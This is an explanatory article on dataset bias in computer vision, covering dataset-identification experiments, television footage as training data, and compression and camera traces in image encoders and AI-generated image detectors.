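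Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets and reduced every image to a simple description, such as a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail or a tally of edge directions. They trained a linear classifier on these descriptions to identify which dataset each image came from. The best version was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

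Some of this is unsurprising, because some dataset builders wanted city streets and others wanted single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the game using only cars cropped from images in five datasets. The classifier still got 61% right, compared with 20% for guessing. Differences among the cars that were easiest to place may explain this. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

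### Selection, capture and the negative set

Selection bias arises when the way of gathering images favours some kinds over others. ImageNet, for example, over-represents racing cars. A keyword search returns only certain types of picture, and everyone who uses it gets the same types.

Capture bias comes from photographers' habits. Torralba and Efros searched Google Images for "mug" and found that almost all the mugs had their handle on the right. Training software can correct this by mirroring half the pictures, although any writing on those mugs then appears backwards.

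Negative-set bias is bias in the training pictures that don't show the object a classifier has to find. For a boat classifier, the pictures without boats determine whether water is a good enough cue. Suppose a training set has 500 pictures of boats, all on water, and 2,000 pictures without boats, of which 40 show water. Labeling every picture with water as "boat" would then be right in 500 of 540 cases, or 93%. If the boat pictures stayed the same but 1,000 of the others showed rivers, lakes and open sea, the same rule would be right in only a third of cases, and the classifier would need to detect the hull to do well.

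Torralba and Efros trained car detectors on six datasets and tested each detector first against its own dataset's negative examples, then against negatives from all six. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector ranks real cars above everything else. With negatives from all six datasets, the score fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for the SUN09 detector and by 16–18% for the PASCAL and LabelMe detectors. The ImageNet detector did not get worse, which they attribute to the variety of ImageNet's negatives.

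Together, these biases made classifiers perform much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Car classifiers averaged 53.4 on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on the other five. Single comparisons can mislead because some datasets are easier than others. For example, a person classifier trained on PASCAL scored higher on other datasets (27.1) than on PASCAL (20.7). The overall averages avoid this problem because each dataset is used equally often for training and for testing. Torralba and Efros also estimated how useful examples from one dataset are for training a detector for another. For detecting cars in PASCAL, one LabelMe car was about a quarter as useful as one PASCAL car.

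These classifiers were simple by today's standards, so the size of their drops in performance is weak evidence about modern networks. But a better algorithm could not have prevented all of the drops. Torralba and Efros write that if a dataset defines "car" as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side.

Controlled conditions don't remove such biases and may make them worse. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes earlier tests that used only a small, apparently blank patch of background from each image. These tests showed considerably more bias in object datasets photographed in laboratories than in web-photo datasets such as ImageNet.

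Making the dataset larger does not solve the problem either. Goldman and Tsotsos compare the usual way of building a dataset to quota sampling in opinion surveys, where interviewers fill fixed quotas with whoever is convenient. Statisticians can calculate a margin of error for a random sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows, but quota samples offer no such guarantee. A random sample of photographs is usually impossible because nobody can list all the pictures a model might be given. Goldman and Tsotsos allow exceptions, such as every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year, if the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year.

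### The same game with modern collections

Dataset builders have since collected far more images and tried to make them more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) tested whether this had made it harder to tell which dataset an image came from. They used YFCC (100 million photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). After training on a million images from each, a standard network named the right source for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

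The result holds for other collections. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets out of six, and accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. The lowest figure came from CC, DataComp and LAION, and both DataComp and LAION draw on Common Crawl.

Liu and He ruled out memorisation with a control. They split images from YFCC alone into three "pseudo-datasets" and trained a network to tell them apart. With few enough images, the network could memorise the training set perfectly, but it scored about 33% on new images, which is chance level. With the real datasets, more training images improved accuracy on new ones, so the network was learning something the images of a dataset have in common.

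They also considered whether that something might be a trivial property of the files, such as different compression settings. When they added noise, blurred the images or distorted the colours in both training and testing, accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. Shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels reduced it to 68.4%. They concluded that low-level traces were not the main cause.

Two of their other results cast some doubt on that conclusion. A tiny network with only 7,000 adjustable values reached 72.4% accuracy, while 20 researchers averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples. If content distinguished the collections, one might expect people to outperform such a small network.

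### Content or file?

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to isolate the causes. They converted every image into a form that kept only some of its information, trained a new classifier on the converted images, and compared the accuracies.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary images (with shorter training than Liu and He used) | 82.0% |
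| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by another network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only | 70.4% |
| A map of categories such as wall, sky and building | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| A sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
| Named boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
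| The average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

The rows can't be added up, because the outline of a sofa and the word "sofa" carry much of the same information. Most of the converted versions may also contain information they were meant to remove. For example, an edge detector can pick up the edges of compression blocks, and a depth estimator might respond to sharpening.

The captions are the best evidence that content matters, because text has no resolution or compression level. A program wrote the captions from the images, so traces of the image files could in principle have affected the wording, but they would have had to do so consistently enough to reveal the source. Zeng and colleagues then fed the short captions to one image generator and trained a classifier on the resulting pictures. It reached 58.1% accuracy, even though the same generator had produced every picture.

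Zeng and colleagues also found that YFCC has darker pictures, more outdoor scenes and more people, which fits a site where users share personal photos. DataComp has many products and logos on plain backgrounds and the fewest kinds of object per image. They suspect this is due to its filters, which kept images that resembled ImageNet's or that matched their captions according to CLIP. If so, some of DataComp's bias came from ImageNet and CLIP.

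A generator trained on a collection may reproduce that collection's bias in its pictures. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate generator on each of the three datasets, and a classifier could tell which generator had made a picture 77.6% of the time. We would expect this if the generators had learned their collections' biases. But separately trained generators might also leave different traces of their own, so the figure is probably an upper limit on what they inherited.

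Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that file properties explain most of the result. The collections differ in the original size of their images. Training software resizes them all, typically to 224 by 224 pixels, but shrinking a large image leaves different patterns than enlarging a small one. Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures and gave them to a network trained on the real photographs. The network assigned 808 of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, where that size is common, and 510 of 1,000 made at 640 by 640 to CC. This is convincing evidence that the network uses resizing patterns, at least when a picture contains nothing else.

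Saleknia and Sabokrou's estimate of how much these patterns matter is weaker. When they shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9%. But shrinking also destroys fine detail of the scene, and Liu and He still got 78.4% from images of only 64 by 64 pixels, with a hundred times as much training data. Saleknia and Sabokrou also subtracted from each image a copy that they had shrunk and enlarged again. The differences alone gave 88.5%, more than the images themselves. But these differences still contain outlines of objects. They also reveal an image's original size more plainly than the image itself does, because an image that was small to begin with loses almost nothing when it is shrunk and enlarged.

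To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used embeddings from DINOv2, which they regard as largely insensitive to resizing. They grouped the embeddings into three clusters without using information about which dataset each image came from. They conclude that the collections barely differ in content, because the clusters matched the datasets for only 47% of images.

That conclusion does not follow, because a clustering program finds the largest divisions among the images, such as people against products, and every collection may contain both in different proportions. A linear probe trained on the same embeddings with the source labels reached 66.9% accuracy. If DINOv2 is as insensitive to file traces as they assume, the probe must have relied mainly on content. Otherwise, their method does not isolate content. The probe's accuracy is also close to the 64–66% that Zeng and colleagues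 got from captions.

Content alone therefore seems to be enough to identify the source of about two images in three, and file traces probably account for much of the remaining accuracy. The proportions may differ for other kinds of image. For chest X-rays, which all show the same part of the body, *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes the differences between datasets mainly to brightness and texture, much less to anatomy.

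### What a recognisable collection does not prove

Suppose 70% of the photos in one collection and 30% of those in another were taken outdoors. With equal numbers of each, a program that checks only whether a photo was taken outdoors can name the right collection 70% of the time. A cup detector that works equally well indoors and outdoors would be just as accurate on either collection. Any difference between two collections can help a program tell them apart, but it harms another task only if it changes which cues predict the answer, or if one collection contains too few examples of something common in the other.

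The game can also miss a harmful bias if every collection shares it. If every collection showed mugs with the handle on the right, nobody could use the handles to tell the collections apart, but a model trained on any of them might fail on mugs that face the other way. Similarly, Liu and He's three pseudo-datasets were indistinguishable even though they all contained the dark outdoor scenes that set YFCC apart.

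Torralba and Efros measured the harm directly, by testing detectors on other datasets. Liu and He had no labels common to their six collections, so they measured the loss of a self-supervised method instead. On each collection, the model trained on that collection had the lowest loss. Averaged over the six collections, a model trained on a sixth of each had the lowest loss, 1.87, compared with 1.91 for the best model trained on a single collection. Nobody knows how much a difference of this size would affect a practical task.

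A network that learns to name the dataset an image came from can also learn about the objects in the image, apparently because recognising them helps it identify the dataset. Liu and He took networks trained only to name datasets and fitted a linear probe to classify ImageNet's thousand object categories. The probe reached 27.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights and 68.0% for a standard self-supervised model.

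### Learning about people from television

Television footage seems more useful than photographs for training vision models because it shows what people do with objects and rooms over many hours, but it is also one of the most carefully arranged records of human life. Goldman and Tsotsos list, among the biases of image datasets, that people pose and look different when they know someone is photographing them. The same bias applies to nearly everyone who appears on television.

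Vondrick, Pirsiavash and Torralba (2015), in *Anticipating Visual Representations from Unlabeled Video*, downloaded over 600 hours of television shows from YouTube. They trained a network to look at one frame and predict a later one. It didn't have to predict pixels, only the embedding φ that an existing image classifier, AlexNet, would produce for the later frame. The training minimised

Σ ‖ g(xₜ) − φ(xₜ₊Δ) ‖²

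where xₜ is the current frame, g the network's prediction and Δ the delay. Squared error causes a difficulty when the future is open. If a handshake and a hug are equally likely, the best single prediction is the average of their embeddings, which may resemble neither. The network therefore made three predictions, and the training adjusted only the one closest to what really happened.

A classifier trained on a small set of labelled clips then used the predictions to choose among four greetings: a hug, a kiss, a handshake or a high five. Given a single frame from one second before the greeting, the system was right 43.3% of the time. Guessing gives 25%, and a classifier trained directly on frames from before the greeting got about 36%. One person got 71.7% and a majority vote of several people got 85.8%, so the frames held much more information than the system used. In the MIT News article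 *Teaching machines to predict the future*, the researchers suggest the work could lead to robots that plan better and cameras that call for help when someone falls.

The test clips also came from television, so the score can't show whether the network had learned how people greet each other or how television presents a greeting. A camera operator who has read the script can move in before a kiss happens. A tight shot of two faces would then predict a kiss, whatever the two people were doing. This is an inference, since Vondrick and colleagues did not measure how well framing predicts the greeting.

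The researchers also trained the same network on 400 hours of other web video, mostly sports and tutorials. When the final classifier was trained on the embeddings of real frames, the network trained on television scored higher, at 35.4% against 29.1%. When the classifier was trained on each network's own predictions, the two were about level, at 43.3% and 43.6%, so television footage was not essential. Much of what the network needed to learn may be common to any video of people, such as how a reaching arm continues to move. But the final classifier was still trained on television clips in both cases, and could have learned television's conventions from them.

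Their second test used first-person videos of everyday activities instead of television, and the system had to predict which objects would appear five seconds later. According to MIT News, it did 30% better than the baselines but reached an average precision of only 11%. The task would have been hard for any system of the time, so the low score can't be attributed to television.

### Where people sit in a sitcom

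Wang, Girdhar and Gupta, in *Binge Watching* (2017), wanted a model to look at an empty room and predict what a person might do at a given spot. Earlier work used geometry to check where a human figure would fit among simple blocks. Wang and his co-authors object that this method lets people sit on stoves. It also predicts that someone near a door will be walking, when they are more likely to be reaching for the handle. Only observation can show which of the geometrically possible poses are usual.

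Sitcoms show people in the same rooms many times, because the sets are reused from week to week. The living room in *Friends*, for example, appears in all ten seasons. Wang and colleagues searched more than 100 million frames of seven sitcoms for views of empty rooms. They found frames of the same views with actors in them, estimated each actor's pose and copied it into the empty picture. People corrected or discarded the bad matches, which left 28,882 poses in 11,449 views.

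They grouped the poses into 30 classes, trained on six shows and tested on *Friends*. The model's top prediction was right 14.9% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a simpler network and about 3% for guessing. The right class was among its top five predictions 50.9% of the time, only slightly more than the simpler network's 47.3%. These figures understate how sensible the predictions were, since a person could either sit on a bed or stand in front of it. Raters who saw the predicted pose next to the real one found the prediction more realistic 46% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

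Testing on a new show rules out mere memorisation of its rooms. But *Friends* is also a sitcom, so we can't tell from this test which of the model's expectations hold only for sitcoms. None of these studies tried the model in real homes, so what follows is inference from how studios usually film such shows.

- The set generally has no fourth wall. The cameras stand where that wall would be, and the sofa faces them. A household robot sees the sofa from behind as often as from the front.
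- Directors plan where actors stand and move, which they call blocking. They avoid hiding one actor behind another or turning an actor's back to the audience, so the chairs on the near side of a table tend to stay empty. In a home, people use all the chairs.
- The cameras are roughly at the height of an actor's head, and the lighting is bright and even. A robot may have its camera at knee height in a dark hallway.
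- The script calls mostly for talking. It rarely includes somebody scrubbing a floor, and the props stay where the scene needs them.

A model could learn from television footage that people seldom sit in a chair whose back is towards the camera, which would help it equally on *Friends* and *Seinfeld*. If a robot used that model while driving around a kitchen table, its prediction of whether someone would sit in each chair would change as the robot moved, even though the chairs stayed the same. The model would therefore fail the first of the three criteria, that the output stays the same when only the camera changes.

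The training data also had no negative examples, because a sitcom shows where people sit but doesn't identify places where nobody could. For a further test, Wang and colleagues added 9,572 impossible or very unlikely poses, which the model had to separate from real ones without having trained on any such examples. More training data helped, but the simpler network did better when the aim was to find nearly all of the real poses, even if that meant accepting false alarms.

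### The same seven shows as measurements of a room

Pavlakos, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *The One Where They Reconstructed 3D Humans and Environments in TV Shows*, used the same seven sitcoms to estimate where each camera stood, assuming that all the shots of a set show the same static room.

The method, structure from motion, starts by finding points that recur in many frames, such as the corner of a picture frame. Suppose point j has the unknown position Xⱼ in the room, and camera i has the unknown orientation Rᵢ, position (expressed through tᵢ) and focal length (in Kᵢ). If π stands for dividing by distance, as a pinhole camera does, the point should appear in the image at π(Kᵢ(RᵢXⱼ + tᵢ)). The program searches for the values that bring these predictions closest to the observed image positions xᵢⱼ:

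minimise Σᵢⱼ ‖ xᵢⱼ − π(Kᵢ(RᵢXⱼ + tᵢ)) ‖²

A count shows why many views help. Each point has three unknown coordinates, and each camera has seven unknowns (three for position, three for orientation and one for focal length). One can subtract seven in total, because the origin, the orientation and the scale of the whole reconstruction are arbitrary. Each sighting of a point supplies two measurements. With 100 points visible in every picture:

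| Pictures | Measurements | Unknowns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 300 |
| 2 | 400 | 307 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 363 |

One picture is not enough to determine the room, as with the two cups of different sizes. Two views from different positions are enough in principle, and ten give so many extra measurements that a wrong solution will usually fit them poorly.

For each set, Pavlakos and colleagues used between 1,000 and 5,000 frames from one season, taken just before and after cuts, where the viewpoint changes most. A program masked out the actors, because their movement would break the assumption of a fixed room. The cuts then helped locate the actors. The last frame before a cut and the first after it show the same person at almost the same moment from two directions, so lines of sight from the two cameras cross where the person stands.

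Nobody had measured where the actors stood, so Pavlakos and colleagues compared their results with annotated positions. The average error was 38 cm. Without camera information, it was 889 cm, longer than many living rooms. The recovered cameras also improved estimates from single frames. To test this, they projected the estimated body into the view on the other side of the cut and measured the percentage of joints that landed close to the right place. Using the room's cameras, the actor's body size and the shape of the room, the figure was 88.7%. Leaving out the shape of the room lowered it by about one percentage point, but leaving out the focal length lowered it to 16%, no better than a method that used no information about the room.

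Both studies worked from the same footage. Wang and colleagues treated each view as a separate example of how people use rooms, so nothing in their model's training led it to distinguish the habits of directors from the habits of people who live in flats. They used the persistence of the sets to pair empty views with occupied ones, but trained the model only on the resulting examples. Pavlakos and colleagues built the persistence of the room into their equations and solved for the camera's position. Once that position is known, a change of viewpoint no longer looks like a change in the room. The pixels allow either kind of learning, and the method's assumptions largely determine which occurs.

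But the geometric method gives a narrower result. It recovers the flat in *Friends* but provides no information about a kitchen that no one has filmed, which is what Wang and colleagues wanted to learn about. It also leaves out chairs that move and refrigerator doors that open. And it reconstructs the set as the studio built it. The actors' positions, though recorded more accurately in three dimensions, still reflect how the scene was staged, so a robot that learned from them would still learn that the same chairs stay empty.

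### Tourist photographs

*Building Rome in a Day* (2009), an earlier parallel that Pavlakos and colleagues cite, reconstructed famous places from photographs that tourists had put online. Such pictures come from thousands of people using different cameras in different weather, and they usually have strangers in the foreground. A classifier trained on them would learn a good deal about how tourists photograph monuments, but many views of the same building also provide enough measurements to recover its shape and where each tourist stood.

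Later methods also account for the camera's processing. To fill in the surfaces of the sitcom rooms, Pavlakos and colleagues used NeRF in the Wild, a method designed for uncontrolled photo collections. Roughly, it explains photograph i as

xᵢ = render(S, cᵢ, aᵢ), apart from whatever is only passing through

Here S is the scene, which is the same in all the photographs. The viewpoint cᵢ and the appearance aᵢ, which covers exposure, colour and weather, may differ between photographs. A separate part of the model accounts for passers-by. This resembles the earlier division of an image into scene, photographer and processing, and the method can attempt it because its input photographs are known to show the same place. Ordinary training on a shuffled web collection doesn't supply that information, so an encoder may receive a hundred pictures of one fountain with nothing to indicate that they belong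 together.

The separation works only for things that vary between the pictures. If every tourist came at noon, the method couldn't distinguish the shadows from dark patches of stone. Tourists also stand mostly in front of a building, so there may be thousands of views of its front and almost none of its back. Geometry can recover where each tourist stood, but it can't supply the missing views.

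## Experiments on compression and camera traces

Unlike NeRF in the Wild, an encoder trained on a shuffled collection of web images doesn't keep the scene and the camera's processing in separate variables. Its embedding of a fountain photo may therefore contain information about the phone that took it. Researchers can test for this by keeping the scene fixed and changing only the file or the camera.

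Earlier experiments of this kind mostly measured how much damage a model could tolerate. *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs* (Reich, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 trained models on compressed images and video. Under strong JPEG compression, the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier fell from about 83% to below 20%. This is weak evidence against the model, because strong compression also destroys information about the scene. Milder compression affected classification less. A ResNet-50 lost 1.9% at quality 90 and 3.1% at quality 80. Models that label every pixel of a street scene were more sensitive to compression. At quality 20, one of them mislabelled large areas, including the road, in a picture that still looked much like the original.

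If compression lowers a model's accuracy, it may have removed useful information or added a misleading cue. To separate these effects, researchers need changes so slight that almost no information about the scene is lost.

### What an embedding contains about the file

Ramos and colleagues used such changes to test 47 encoders (24 contrastive vision-language, 12 self-supervised and 11 supervised). They processed each training image with a randomly chosen setting, then trained a linear probe to identify that setting from the frozen encoder's embedding. The six JPEG settings combined quality 75, 85 or 95 with one of two levels of colour detail. They also used three strengths of sharpening, three image sizes (half, original and double), and four interpolation rules, which compute the new pixels when software resizes an image.

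Random guessing would be correct 17% of the time for compression, 33% for sharpening and for size, and 25% for interpolation. On ImageNet pictures, contrastive vision-language models identified compression, sharpening and size with more than 80% accuracy. Some supervised models also did well, mostly those with the ConvNeXt design, a recent type of convolutional network. Self-supervised models generally did worst. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, but the best models did well above chance.

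Camera settings are harder to study because nobody can change them after taking the picture. Ramos and colleagues downloaded 356,459 Flickr photos whose files still recorded the camera and its settings. No photographer appeared in both the training and test sets. But a probe could still infer the settings from the subject of the photo. For example, if people tend to photograph birds with long lenses, it can infer the lens from the bird. To prevent this, they covered the central 95% of every picture, which leaves a border about three pixels wide on an input of 224 by 224 pixels. With that much hidden, the encoders could no longer support object classification.

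The border still revealed something about the camera. With every contrastive vision-language model, the probe named the right manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and with some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers. Some supervised models stayed below 20%, and no self-supervised model passed 30%. Accuracy was higher when Ramos and colleagues hid less of the picture, which suggests that a photo's subject is correlated with the camera used and that the mask was necessary.

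### When the camera changes the answer

A probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether that information affects a search, Ramos and colleagues built PairCams, a set of 730 objects and scenes, each photographed once with a phone and once with an older digital camera. They kept the angle the same, used no flash and left exposure and white balance on automatic.

The task was to compare embeddings to match a query picture with a picture of the same scene from the other type of camera. The incorrect candidates all came from the correct match's type of camera in one condition and from the query's type in the other. The query and the correct match stayed the same, so any difference in the results must come from the incorrect candidates.

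Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query. Contrastive vision-language models showed the largest difference, and a model that had found the partner nearly every time could find it less than 85% of the time. An encoder could rate a picture of a different object as more similar to the query than a picture of the same object, only because it came from a similar camera. This fails the first criterion, that the output stays the same when only the camera or the file changes.

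For compression and other processing, the researchers could choose the setting of every image. They classified each ImageNet test image by a vote among the ten training images with the most similar embeddings, and compared five set-ups. To illustrate the set-ups with invented numbers, suppose the test image shows a cup, and the training set contains cups and bowls. Other cups have a similarity of 0.60 to the test image, bowls have 0.57, and sharing the test image's compression setting adds 0.05.

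| Set-up | Compression of the cups | Compression of the bowls | Most similar cup | Most similar bowl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-same | Same as test image | Same as test image | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| All-diff | Different | Different | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Pos-same | Same as test image | Different | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Neg-same | Different | Same as test image | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Uniform | Random | Random | 0.65 | 0.62 |

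Only neg-same produces the wrong answer, because the bowls get the bonus and the cups don't. In all-diff, no image gets the bonus, so the ranking doesn't change. Most earlier robustness studies resemble all-diff because they use clean training images and altered test images, so they could easily have missed the effect.

The real results had the same pattern. All-diff and uniform were typically slightly below all-same, while pos-same and neg-same differed significantly from all-same for some models and types of processing. Contrastive vision-language models changed most, followed by some supervised models, again mainly ConvNeXt, and self-supervised models changed least. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Interpolation usually had no significant effect.

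Pos-same and neg-same are deliberate extremes, unlike any ordinary collection. They require a new training set for every test image, in which each training image's setting depends on whether its label matches the test image's. Ramos and colleagues regard uniform as more realistic, and the loss there was small. The experiment shows that compression can determine an answer, but it does not show that this happens often. A single search could still come close to neg-same, for example if someone photographed a cup with a phone and searched a catalogue in which all the cups were studio pictures and the only phone pictures showed bowls.

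### Why the traces are there

In their first study, Ramos and colleagues could not determine where the sensitivity came from. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, propose that compression and camera settings correlate with labels and captions in the training data, so a network can lower its loss by recognising them. To measure the correlation, they used Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between two sets of categories:

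V = √( χ² / (n(k − 1)) ), with χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here n is the number of images, and k is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. For every combination of class and setting, O is the observed number of images and E is the number expected if class and setting were independent. V is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the association is as strong as it can be. Suppose a collection has 500 cups and 500 bowls, and 300 of the cups and 200 of the bowls are heavily compressed. All four expected counts are 250, so χ² is 40 and V is 0.2. Someone who guessed the object from the compression alone would be right 60% of the time.

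Stojnić and colleagues found a V of 0.047 between JPEG settings and object classes in ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the much larger ImageNet-21k. Part of each value may be due to chance, because with many classes and a limited number of images, V comes out above zero even for settings assigned at random. Chance alone would give about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million images, and about 0.04 for ImageNet-21k, which has nearly 22,000 classes and about 14 million images. If the published values include this effect, the real associations are nearer 0.04 for ImageNet-1k and 0.05 for ImageNet-21k.

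Models trained on ImageNet-21k were also consistently more sensitive to traces than models of the same four designs trained on ImageNet-1k. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the two datasets also differ in size and variety, and the training recipes differed.

### Tying compression to classes

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 JPEG settings by combining eleven quality levels between 75 and 95 with two levels of colour detail. They randomly assigned one setting to each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k, so about 45 classes shared each setting. They then recompressed every image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. This makes V roughly equal to p. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each value of p.

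When p is 1, knowing the compression setting narrows the possible classes from 1,000 to about 45. Identifying one class in 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, and the setting provides 4.5 of them without any information about the object.

On ordinary test images, a weak tie between compression and image labels did not noticeably change accuracy, but a strong tie reduced it significantly. On test images compressed by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose as the tie became stronger. Testing only on held-out images from the tied collection would therefore give the highest score to the network that relied most on compression.

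Stronger ties also widened the accuracy gap between pos-same and neg-same, and made compression easier to read from the embeddings. The probes also got better at identifying resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although the researchers had not tied any of these to the classes. They conclude that the network learned to use fine pixel patterns in general. Probes at successive depths support this. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, compression and resizing become easier to read over the first three of five blocks, and then become harder to read. After training with a strong tie between compression and class, both remain easy to read in the deeper blocks.

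When p was 0, the probe identified compression hardly better than chance, and worse than it did for a network trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original ImageNet contains a usable correlation. Alternatively, the variety in the p = 0 collection, where every class appears at all 22 settings, may train the network to ignore compression.

The main result also held for two vision transformers, which are a different type of network, and when class was tied to image size. It was apparently stronger when the researchers tied all the images in some classes than when they tied some of the images in every class. The first case resembles a web collection in which a few classes come mainly from one shop or archive.

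Camera settings correlate with captions, too. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, still have camera data. Stojnić and colleagues sorted their captions into 6,238 topics. Pictures about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. Aperture differed between pictures of weddings and eyewear, and exposure time differed between pictures of birds and kitchens.

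They drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each and measured the association (V) between topics and combinations of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and sensitivity. V was 0.255 in a subset drawn uniformly, 0.396 in one that concentrated each combination on its 40 most frequent topics, and 0.166 in one that evened out the topics. These values can't be compared with those for ImageNet, which concern compression and object classes.

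The researchers then trained encoders on each subset with CLIP's method. Encoders trained on the subset with the strongest association were consistently the most affected by camera and file traces and the worst at classifying objects. Those trained on the subset with the weakest association classified objects best and tended to be less affected by the traces. The probes for camera information gave a less clear result. This experiment is somewhat weaker evidence about the cause than the compression experiment, because choosing images by topic changes a subset's content as well as its cameras. However, the researchers report that the mix of topics stayed broadly similar.

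Self-supervised encoders train without labels or captions that could correlate with the traces. But DINOv2 and similar models learn partly by matching altered views of the same image, and those views share a camera and a compression history. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that this is why such models are less sensitive to the traces but still affected by them.

### Remedies and their costs

Ramos and colleagues suspected that contrastive vision-language models were so sensitive because they train without strong augmentation. To test this, they trained a CLIP-style model on 15 million captioned images, with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. The augmented version carried much weaker traces of processing, and those traces affected its classifications much less. Camera traces also weakened, but less consistently. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because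 SigLIP also trains without strong augmentation, yet it carries less information about compression than some other contrastive models.

Stojnić and colleagues tried the same combination on ResNet-50. Blur alone reduced the model's sensitivity to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Colour changes, greyscale and blur together reduced both.

Their other remedy works on a finished encoder, so nobody has to train it again. It adds one linear layer, f, which transforms the embedding x into f(x), and trains it in two alternating steps:

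1. With f fixed, a linear classifier h learns to identify the JPEG setting of an image from f(x).
2. With h fixed, f changes so that h's answers become as uncertain as possible and images with the same setting move apart, while f(x) stays close to the original embedding.

The researchers repeated the two steps ten times, using ImageNet pictures they had recompressed. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. "Distraction" is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between pos-same and neg-same for compression, and between the two PairCams conditions for cameras.

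| Remedy | Probe: compression | Probe: resizing | Probe: manufacturer | Distraction: compression | Distraction: camera | Object accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.3% | 63.4% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Colour changes, greyscale and blur | 30.7% | 53.1% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Linear layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

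Each remedy lowered object accuracy by about one point, and the two together lowered it by 1.7 points. Neither removed the traces, which could still be predicted better than by guessing (17% for compression, 33% for resizing and 11% for manufacturer). The linear layer was trained only on compression but also weakened the other traces, which again suggests that networks pick up fine pixel patterns as a group. On released encoders such as CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, the layer left object accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly.

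In the first row, even the gap between the most helpful and the most harmful arrangements of compression settings was under three points, so the problem seems modest for this network. But an average over ImageNet can hide worse performance on particular tasks. For example, a model trained to ignore colour changes might do worse at judging whether fruit is ripe.

Augmentation raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%. Much of that gain could come from a weaker reliance on colour, which is unrelated to compression or cameras. The linear layer is better evidence because it targeted only compression. It improved accuracy on several altered versions of ImageNet, mostly for the encoders that had been most sensitive to traces, but it sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

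### Detectors of generated images

Some tasks require information about the history of the file. A detector of AI-generated images has to distinguish a photograph of a cup from a generated picture of one, and what the picture shows may not help. An encoder that discarded all fine pixel patterns would discard much of the evidence. But if the real and generated pictures in a training set also differ in file format, a detector can score well by recognising the format.

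Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found this flaw in most of the common datasets of the time. The photographs were JPEGs of many sizes, while the generated images were losslessly compressed PNGs in a few fixed sizes. In GenImage, one of the largest datasets, the photographs came from ImageNet, and most had a JPEG quality of 96.

Grommelt and colleagues first compressed the generated images, and detectors trained on GenImage began to classify many of them as real. Compression might have destroyed the marks left by the generator, so they also tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such marks. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney recognised 80.5% of these photographs as real. After JPEG compression at quality 95, it recognised 94.8%, and at quality 60, all of them. The detector must therefore have treated compression itself as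 a sign that an image was real.

Detectors also made more mistakes on real photographs that were close in size to the generated images in their training set. When the researchers removed the differences in compression and size, two standard networks became more accurate on images from unfamiliar generators, by more than 11 percentage points. The file differences had therefore hidden the detectors' weakness on familiar generators and caused errors on unfamiliar ones.

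Dataset builders have since tried to remove such differences. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) used a version of GenImage in which the generated images were compressed about as much as the photographs. It also used other test sets in which images were generated from descriptions of real ones, so that the real and generated images had similar content.

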